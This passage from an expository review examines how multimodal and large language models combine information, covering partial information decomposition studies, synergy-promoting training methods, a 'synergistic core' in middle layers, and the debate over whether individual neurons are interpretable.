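Fang and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing question by always leaving it in place. They studied models that accept video, sound and text, and decomposed

I(video, sound; answer | text)

so a model that received only the video still had the question. They used questions about recorded musical performances from a dataset called MUSIC-AVQA, in three groups of 1,800. Some questions mainly require listening, some mainly require looking, and some require both, such as whether the violin in the video is playing the higher pitch.

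Synergy was a small part of the information in every case:

| Model | Synergy share, sound questions | Synergy share, visual questions | Synergy share, combined questions | Accuracy on combined questions, with and without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 15% | 9% | 10% | 57.8%, 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 12% | 7% | 10% | 52.0%, 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 16% | 9% | 13% | 62.0%, 58.0% |

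On the combined questions, about 60% of the information was unique to the video, and removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The models can use sound, since removing it from the sound questions lowered VITA-1.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 25.4%. Either they fail to combine sound with video when they should, or many of the combined questions can be answered from the video alone.

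The synergistic share was higher for questions that mainly require audio than for those that require both audio and visual input. Questions that require both had the largest amount of synergy, but also the most total information. A model's synergistic share therefore doesn't simply increase with how much a task requires combining inputs.

Shuffling the videos among the examples hurt accuracy more than shuffling the sound, which fits the greater reliance on video. In one example, with the same video and sound, synergy in the late layers was lower for a question about which instrument was playing than for one about pitch. Whether a model combines two modalities depends on its training and on the question.

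### Why training can leave modalities uncombined

Ordinary training rewards a correct answer however the model arrives at it. If the text alone is usually enough to answer, or if the image and the text contain the same clue, a model can achieve a low error without combining the two. *SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska et al., 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial task. One modality was enough in 45% of the examples, either modality was enough in another 45%, and the remaining 10% required the XOR of both. A standard network answered 94.4% of all test examples correctly but only 50.1% of the XOR examples, which is no better than guessing.

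In experiments by Kontras and colleagues, the network memorized the few XOR examples it was trained on, so its error fell to zero on those examples but rose on new ones. They also tested the popular explanation that easy examples drown out the hard ones or pull the weights in a conflicting direction, and found neither effect. The XOR examples produced the strongest training signal of the three groups, and the groups' signals hardly conflicted.

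Pretraining can also be an obstacle to synergy. Many image encoders, including the one in LLaVA-1.5, come from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give an image and its caption similar vectors and to keep mismatched pairs apart. Only information that the image and the caption share helps with this. *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?* (Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the modalities share nearly all the relevant information, such methods learn only the redundant part. If a caption mentions a dog but not the color of its collar, the encoder may discard the color, and the language model then can't combine it with a question about the collar.

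Synergy also seems harder to learn than redundancy, even when a network has the necessary information. Liang and colleagues tested ten kinds of small multimodal networks and found an average of 0.41 bits of redundancy but only 0.21 bits of synergy. Some of that gap may come from underestimating synergy, as BATCH did on the artificial data. The best network was 74% accurate on the dataset that required synergy and 75% on the redundant one, so a network can overcome the difficulty.

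### Training methods that favor synergy

Dufumier and colleagues modified contrastive learning in a method called CoMM. It makes two randomly altered versions of each image-text pair, for example by changing the image's colors. A network merges each altered pair into a single vector, and training makes the two vectors similar. Because each vector represents both modalities together, it can keep synergistic information as well as shared and unique information. Additional loss terms bring the vectors for each modality alone closer to the merged ones.

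The alterations must preserve the information that later tasks will need. For example, changing the colors in a photograph of a yellow flower would destroy the link with a caption that mentions yellow. But nobody knows in advance exactly which information that is.

A controlled test used pairs of images showing textured, colored shapes. The network had to recognize whether the texture in the first image and the color in the second were on a fixed list of matches. Of the four methods tested, only CoMM captured this synergy in addition to the shared and unique features. On four real classification tasks, a simple classifier on top of CoMM's vectors averaged 65.2% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for ordinary contrastive learning and 58.7% for the best alternative. But after further training with labels, CoMM reached 69.9%, practically level with a supervised version of that alternative at 69.8%.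 CoMM's benefit may be largest when labels are scarce.

SynIB, the method that Kontras and colleagues propose, instead penalizes a network for being confident when part of its input is missing:

loss = error with both modalities + λ · D(prediction with one modality masked ‖ reference)

D measures how far a prediction is from a fixed, uncertain reference distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the car example, a network given only the question should assign "yes" and "no" equal probability. Unlike dropout, which trains a network to stay accurate when units are missing, SynIB trains it to make uncertain predictions when a modality is missing.

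The masking can be random or learned. The learned version finds the features that let one modality predict the answer alone and masks the rest. If the network is still confident, it must be relying on clues from single modalities, which the penalty discourages. In the artificial task, accuracy on the XOR examples rose from 50% to 87% with random masks and 89% with learned ones.

The researchers also tested SynIB on real tasks. To find examples that depend on synergy, they selected those that every single-modality network got wrong. SynIB raised accuracy on these examples by 7.8 percentage points over the best competing method in MUStARD, a sarcasm dataset, by 3.6 points in a humor dataset and by 3.0 points in a hateful-meme dataset. It raised overall accuracy by up to 3.8 points, also in MUStARD, but lowered it by 0.9 points in the humor dataset.

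The gains on the selected examples come partly from how the researchers chose them. With two possible answers, the single-modality networks score 0% on these examples by definition, while a coin toss would score 50%. Any method that moves a network away from single-modality predictions therefore tends to do better on them, even if the network doesn't integrate the modalities. The overall gains on MUStARD are better evidence, since they can't come from this selection. Kontras and colleagues also created a test in which some clips show one emotion while the voice expresses another, and the network has to label these as ironic. They measured irony detection with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. When irony was rare, SynIB scored 16.3 and the strongest competing method 14.1. When it was more common, the scores were 21.7 and 17.6.

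CoMM and SynIB have so far been tested on much smaller networks than today's vision-language models. Fang and colleagues tried a related idea at a larger scale by reweighting training examples. They tripled the weight of 389 MMBench examples in which combining the modalities seemed useful but synergy was low, and halved the weight of 746 in which the text dominated. Compared with equal weighting, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's synergy on the MMStar benchmark from 1.20 to 1.36 bits and its accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3%. This weighting also did better than random weighting.

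In Gemma3-12B, the same procedure left synergy almost unchanged, at 0.21 bits instead of 0.20, and lowered MMStar accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%. Choosing the right examples can apparently strengthen a model's tendency to combine modalities, but may not create that tendency in a model that lacks it.

### Measuring units before and after adding a modality

The LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen results show that multimodal training can increase synergy between modalities in some models. None of these studies measured synergy among units before and after a model gained a new modality, so they don't show whether that increases too.

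LLaVA-1.5 would suit that experiment because its training starts from a text-only model. Researchers could choose a fixed set of units, such as the attention heads in certain layers, and measure the synergistic information they carry about the correct answers to a set of text-only questions. They would then train one copy of the model on images and questions, and another on the same questions with written descriptions in place of the images. Both copies would learn the answer format and receive the same amount of training, so neither factor could explain a difference in synergy between them.

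Afterward, the researchers would measure the same units again, on the original questions and on new ones with images or descriptions. They should compare the copies at similar accuracy and report S − R, which doesn't depend on a redundancy rule. If adding a modality favors joint codes, as Proca and colleagues expect, S − R should rise more in the copy that learned from images. If it rises equally in both, the new modality isn't the cause. If the model combines the image and the question and then stores each result in a single unit, S − R might not rise at all, even as synergy between the image and the question grows.

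## Is capability in large language models stored in synergistic components?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy among the units of several language models and concluded that the most synergistic units are a main cause of the models' performance. Other researchers examined individual neurons in similar models and concluded that most have a single function that can be described. The experiments don't all test the same sense of "stored", so the two conclusions may not conflict.

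### What "stored" could mean

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which stay fixed while it answers. A model that can name the capital of France still has that ability while it answers a question about cooking. PID describes the activity of units on particular inputs, so it can show how a model uses an ability. It gives only indirect evidence about which weights produce that ability.

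Information in the network's activity can be held in a single unit, copied across several units, or present only in the joint state of several units. The table shows what to expect from two units under each arrangement.

| How two units hold the information | Readable from one unit | Lost if one unit is removed | Lost if both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate bit in each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
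| Two copies of one bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One bit as an XOR | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Removing one unit does the same damage whether the pair holds two separate bits or one joint bit, as in the XOR code. Removing both distinguishes these cases, because the second removal adds to the loss when the bits are separate but does no further damage in the XOR code. If the units are copies, nothing is lost until both are removed. The pattern would be less clear in real experiments, because they measure accuracy rather than bits and missing input may disrupt later layers, as it did in the small-network lesions.

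The arrangements also differ in how they respond to retraining. If only one unit holds a piece of information, changing that unit should be enough to change the information. If several units hold copies, the network can still use the other copies after one is retrained. If a group of units holds the information jointly, changing any one of them easily disturbs it, but changing only that information is hard, because each unit may belong to many groups and an adjustment that works for one group can disrupt another.

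### The capacity argument

Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy has far more representational capacity than unique or redundant information, because the number of possible groups of units grows much faster than the number of units. Ten units form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and the number of terms in a PID grows even faster. They suggest that limited resources push systems from redundancy toward synergy as they become more capable.

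But having many groups of units doesn't increase the number of bits a network can store. Ten on/off units can hold at most 10 bits at a time, and all the terms of the decomposition have to fit within that total. The 45 pairs have 45 XORs, but nine of them determine the other 36, since the XOR of units 1 and 2 and the XOR of units 2 and 3 together give the XOR of units 1 and 3. Ten units that each hold a separate bit also reach the 10-bit maximum, without any joint code, so unique information avoids wasting capacity on duplication just as well as synergy does.

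Representing outcomes as combinations of units requires fewer units than giving each outcome its own. Five on/off units can distinguish 32 outcomes, while a one-hot code needs 32 units. But each unit in the five-unit code supplies one independent bit, and whether any of this information counts as synergy depends on the redundancy rule, as it does for the two-bit copy. Superposition can also represent more features than there are units, but it works best when few features are active at once.

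A joint code is also useful only if later layers can decode it, and a single weighted sum can't decode an XOR. The pressure to share units should weaken as networks get wider, and Riedl and Rosas themselves list width among the design choices that lower synergy. The capacity argument is therefore a good reason to expect little wasteful copying where capacity is scarce, but a much weaker reason to expect the largest models to store most of their knowledge synergistically.

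### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied the method that Luppi and colleagues had used on brain scans. They gave language models about 60 short prompts in six categories, ranging from grammar correction and arithmetic to imagining a city that floats in the sky. The model generated 100 tokens for each prompt, and they recorded the size of every attention head's output at every token. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, which routes each token to a few of its many experts, they recorded the experts' outputs instead.

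This gives each head a series of 100 numbers per prompt. The researchers followed the brain study's method, treating each token as a time step. They decomposed the information that each pair of heads carries from one step to the next, then scored every head by its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank.

The middle layers were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were the most redundant. This pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and among DeepSeek's experts. The researchers call the middle layers the synergistic core and compare them to association cortex in the human brain, which lies between the regions for sensing and for movement. As in the brain, the network of synergistic links had higher global efficiency, with fewer steps between a typical pair of units, than the network of redundant links, which was more modular, with tighter clusters.

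The arch develops during training and isn't built into the architecture. In Pythia-1B, an open model with checkpoints saved at many points in training, the ranks had no visible order at first. The arch appeared gradually and then stabilized.

The Pythia result is evidence that training redistributes synergy relative to redundancy across the layers. It doesn't show that the total amount of synergy grew, so it differs from the growth that Proca and colleagues reported in small networks. With n heads, the synergy and redundancy rankings both contain the numbers 1 to n, so the differences between them average zero at every checkpoint. If the middle layers move up, other layers have to move down. If training halved every head's synergy and left redundancy unchanged, no head's rank would change.

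The plots also rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. Small chance differences between the layers of an untrained network therefore fill the same range as large differences in a trained one, so the curves can't show how strong the separation is. Comparing raw synergy and redundancy at each checkpoint with a random baseline would show both the strength of the separation and any overall growth.

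Other choices could also affect the ranks. The paper's methods section gives I_min as the redundancy rule, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI. Under either rule, two independent signals count as partly synergistic if the target keeps them separate. The target here includes both heads' next outputs, so two heads that each predict only their own future could score as a synergistic pair. The paper also doesn't report two checks that Riedl and Rosas recommend for measurements over time, which are comparing the results with shuffled blocks of the same series and repeating the analysis with a different time lag.

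Some outside evidence fits the finding that early layers are redundant. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a measure from cooperative game theory that assigns each group of heads the value its subgroups don't account for. By this measure, every group of three heads it analyzed in the first layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, was redundant. This supports only one end of the arch, because the analysis didn't compare these layers with the middle ones. The BERT result may also reflect a limit of the estimator. Nearly all pairs of heads had the same value, 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the result expected if 500 samples were treated as 500 distinct states.

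### Damaging and retraining the core

To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off units in four models, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Both the damaged and the intact model received the text that the intact one had written, so an early difference couldn't lead to completely different answers. In all four models, removing the most synergistic units first changed the probabilities more than random removal did, averaged over five random orders.

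The researchers also tested accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, because a changed prediction isn't necessarily a worse one. They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the redundant heads, or a random selection. Noise in the synergistic heads lowered accuracy the most and noise in the redundant heads the least.

The retraining experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. The researchers updated only half of its attention heads, choosing the most synergistic, the most redundant, or a random half. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. In reinforcement learning, it attempted problems from the MATH training set, and training reinforced its more successful attempts. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 5,000 steps with eight attempts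 per step.

| Training | Synergistic half against random half | Synergistic half against redundant half |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Better, g ≈ 1.4 | Better, g ≈ 5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Here g is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs, with a correction for small samples. A modest gain can produce a large g if results vary little between runs. For example, if accuracy varied by 0.4 percentage points between runs, a g of 5 would mean a gap of about 2 points.

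With only five runs per condition, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no advantage over random heads to twice the observed advantage. The comparison with redundant heads is much more secure. For each run, the researchers reported the best of six checkpoints, chosen on the same benchmark they used for the final comparison. This favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates, but it would create a difference between conditions only if it affected them unequally.

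Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two kinds of training with evidence that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorization and reinforcement learning encourages generalization. They suggest that a model could memorize solutions in any heads but needs the synergistic ones to generalize. That is possible, but the two experiments also used different data and different training signals. Five runs could easily miss a moderate difference under supervised training, and a significant effect in only one experiment doesn't show that the effects differ.

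### Is synergy the reason these heads matter?

The ranks follow an arch, so the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the most redundant ones are mostly near the input and output. Any general advantage of the middle layers would therefore look like an advantage of synergy. In retraining, for instance, a change to the middle layers can use information that earlier layers have assembled, and later layers can still process the result, even if the heads have no synergy.

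Earlier findings conflict on how much a layer's position matters. Some of the pruning studies that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues discuss found that removing middle layers causes little loss, which would make the damage from noise in the core surprising. Others found that middle layers have the richest representations and matter most for generalizing to unfamiliar data. The researchers propose that the pruning studies used tasks that needed little integration.

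The random selections control for the number of heads but not for their position, because they are spread over the whole model. The paper reports no control that matches layers. One could split the heads within each layer and train the more synergistic half in one set of runs and the less synergistic half in the other, so that both halves contain the same number of heads from every layer. If the advantage disappeared, position would be enough to explain the original result.

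Low redundancy is another possible explanation. A head gets a high score by ranking high in synergy, low in redundancy, or both. Damaging a head with few backups should hurt performance more than damaging one with many, even if the head works entirely on its own. This would also explain why noise in the redundant heads did the least harm. To isolate the effect of synergy, researchers would have to compare heads with similar redundancy but different synergy.

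The removal experiments also don't establish that heads store capability jointly, as the XOR pair stores information. The researchers removed heads cumulatively, and removing independent heads in order of importance would produce the same steep curve. To test for joint storage, they would need to remove two heads separately and then together, and check whether the combined damage equals the sum of the separate damages. So far, the interventions show that the ranking identifies heads that matter for mathematics and respond well to reinforcement learning, but not that these heads matter because of their synergy.

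### The case for readable neurons

Besides attention heads, a language model contains blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which sit between the attention layers. They contain many of the model's weights and, researchers believe, much of its factual knowledge. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list the omission of MLPs as a limitation. The strongest recent evidence for local storage comes from the neurons inside MLPs.

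For several years, most researchers thought these neurons were a poor place to look, because many respond to unrelated inputs. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known examples of neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated inputs, in an older image model. One responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

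In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles. The estimate depends on which weak activations are ignored and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

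The essay drew criticism as well as praise. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because one can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how a million of them together produce an argument or a computer program.

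A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one clearly dominant function. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage.

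Although a few strong activations have most of the effect, a model may still need many neurons for each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Some of the apparent selectivity may come from the router that assigns tokens to experts. In two models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, though inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

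Narrow skills can depend on far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They scored every neuron's influence on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the others to their average activity. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. When they instead set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared, so the other MLP neurons could not compensate for them.

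Arora and colleagues also traced two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This is evidence that small, identifiable groups of neurons store the capability, but it doesn't show whether the neurons within a group duplicate one another, contribute separately, or work only in combination.

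### Facts spread over many readable neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows program, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to a running total that later layers read. The paper reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two questions with little in common, one about password-cracking software and the other about the Gospels. It adds "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

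They also found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is distributed but still readable. This counts against storage in a single neuron, and equally against storage in a single copy of a fragile joint code, which would fail as soon as any one of its neurons changed.

Adding up many small contributions would explain both the robustness and the readability. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 point to the score of the correct answer, while the best wrong answer has 6.5 points. Removing any three neurons leaves the correct answer ahead with 7 points, but removing a fourth leaves it with 6, and the wrong answer wins. No single neuron is necessary or sufficient, although each has a clear role. The neurons behave like a set of copies when few are removed and like a joint code when many are.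 MMI can also assign synergy to such contributions even though they only add up, as in the earlier example of a unit that sums two Gaussian sources.

Retraining does not reliably show where a model stores a fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Reinforcement learning on synergistic heads could likewise improve a model's mathematics by making better use of knowledge in the MLP neurons. The heads would then control the capability without containing it.

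### Why neurons can be both readable and synergistic

A neuron is readable if someone can describe when it is active or what it contributes. Synergy concerns the information that several neurons together provide about a particular target. For example, a model might have to classify whether a city (Austin or Sacramento) is the capital of a state (Texas or California). One neuron is active for Austin, and another is active for Texas. Each has a single role that can be described in one word, so both are readable.

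If the four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone gives any information about the correct answer, because each city and each state appears equally often in true and false pairings. Together they determine the answer, which is "yes" when both are active or both are silent. Any redundancy rule that avoids negative terms must therefore count this one bit of information as synergy. A neuron in the next layer can then represent "yes" by itself, which makes the same computation synergistic at one layer and local at the next. Ehrlich and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers, where codes were simpler closer to the output.

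The neuron studies contain hints of this kind of dependence. You can't tell from the neuron that adds "John" whether the text is about software or scripture, so later layers have to get that information from other neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons with several roles perform them in combination with different parts of the network, so you have to know what else is active to know which role a neuron is performing.

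So Cammarata could be right about individual neurons while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues are right about heads. The two lines of research also addressed different questions. A direct comparison would take neurons whose functions are already known and measure how much information they jointly carry about the correct answer. If most of that information were available from single neurons, capability would be local in a stronger sense than any of the neuron studies have established.

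### Does emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. AI researchers often call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly as models get larger, but some of those jumps result from how benchmarks are scored. The proposed definition would turn the vague phrase "more than the sum of its parts" into a claim that can be tested by measurement.

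The proposal is more useful for ruling claims out than for establishing them. If a single component provides all the system's information about an outcome, there is little reason to credit the collective. "Only if" makes synergy a necessary condition, but in their example about people working with AI, Riedl and Rosas treat any positive amount as enough. By that standard, a unit that adds two noisy numbers would qualify, and so would most random systems. Under MMI, even two bits that pass through a network without interacting would qualify. Riedl and Rosas also call for null models and a second redundancy rule in their guidelines, and separating interesting cases from trivial ones depends largely on those requirements.

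Whether an ability is emergent also depends on which parts one chooses. In the example with Austin and Texas, the ability to recognize capitals is emergent relative to the neurons for cities and states, but not relative to a layer that contains a "yes" neuron. A claim of emergence under this definition should therefore specify the parts, the target and the time scale.

The synergistic core doesn't yet meet the definition, because the target in that study was the heads' own next outputs, not whether the model's answer was right. Riedl and Rosas rank evidence in ascending order, from detecting synergy to locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it, and making predictions from it. They count the removal of synergistic heads as evidence of a causal role and the reinforcement learning result as evidence of control. Because those experiments didn't account for layer position, they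 are causal evidence about a group of heads, but not about synergy.

### Uneven ability and joint information

Language models can pass a bar exam and then fail a simple puzzle, a pattern known as jagged intelligence. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that models fail where the answer depends on considering several factors together, as in the earlier question about walking or driving to a car wash. Researchers could test this by calculating the synergy between a task's factors and the right answer, then comparing it with models' accuracy. If they are right, accuracy should fall as synergy rises, even among tasks that people find equally hard. The conjecture would be wrong if accuracy were unrelated to synergy, or if difficulty for people explained the failures better.

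This is one of the more testable ideas in the field, but choosing the factors is difficult. In the car wash question, the factors could be the distance (near or far) and the purpose of the trip (whether it requires the car). One should drive if the distance is far or the trip requires the car, which is an OR gate. OR has the same decomposition as AND, so between 23% and 62% of the information is synergistic, depending on the rule. In the case that models got wrong, the purpose alone determines the answer, because a trip that requires the car requires driving however short it is. With these factors, the mistake looks more like giving too much weight to the distance than like failing to integrate two clues. A different choice of factors could give a different diagnosis, so researchers would have to fix the factors before seeing which questions models fail.

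Performance also depends on the amount of training. Modular addition is completely synergistic, but a network with one hidden layer can learn it given enough examples and training time. A fair test would therefore also have to account for how often similar problems appeared in training, which outsiders can rarely check for commercial models.

Riedl and Rosas cite three kinds of support. First, noise in the synergistic core damages mathematical ability. Second, Liang and colleagues provide evidence that small multimodal networks capture less synergy than redundancy. Third, research on how models track the beliefs of characters in a story finds that they mostly represent each character's beliefs separately, and use dedicated attention heads to combine them only when one character's beliefs depend on another's. All three fit the conjecture, but none of the studies compares success and failure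 across tasks with measured amounts of synergy.

A related conjecture is that part of a model's capability lies outside its units, in the text it writes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Riedl and Rosas suggest that this breaks a highly synergistic problem into pieces, because the model can look up partial results in the text instead of combining everything in one pass. In the example about capitals, a model could first write that Austin is in Texas and then compare two names. They predict that a reasoning model will have less synergy per pass than an ordinary one, and that extra reasoning will help less with problems that are hard to break up.

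The measurement proposed for the first prediction is the difference between synergy and redundancy ranks. Those differences average zero in every model, so they can't show that one model has less synergy overall than another. The test would need the actual amounts of synergy, measured over the same kinds of units in both models and compared at equal total information.
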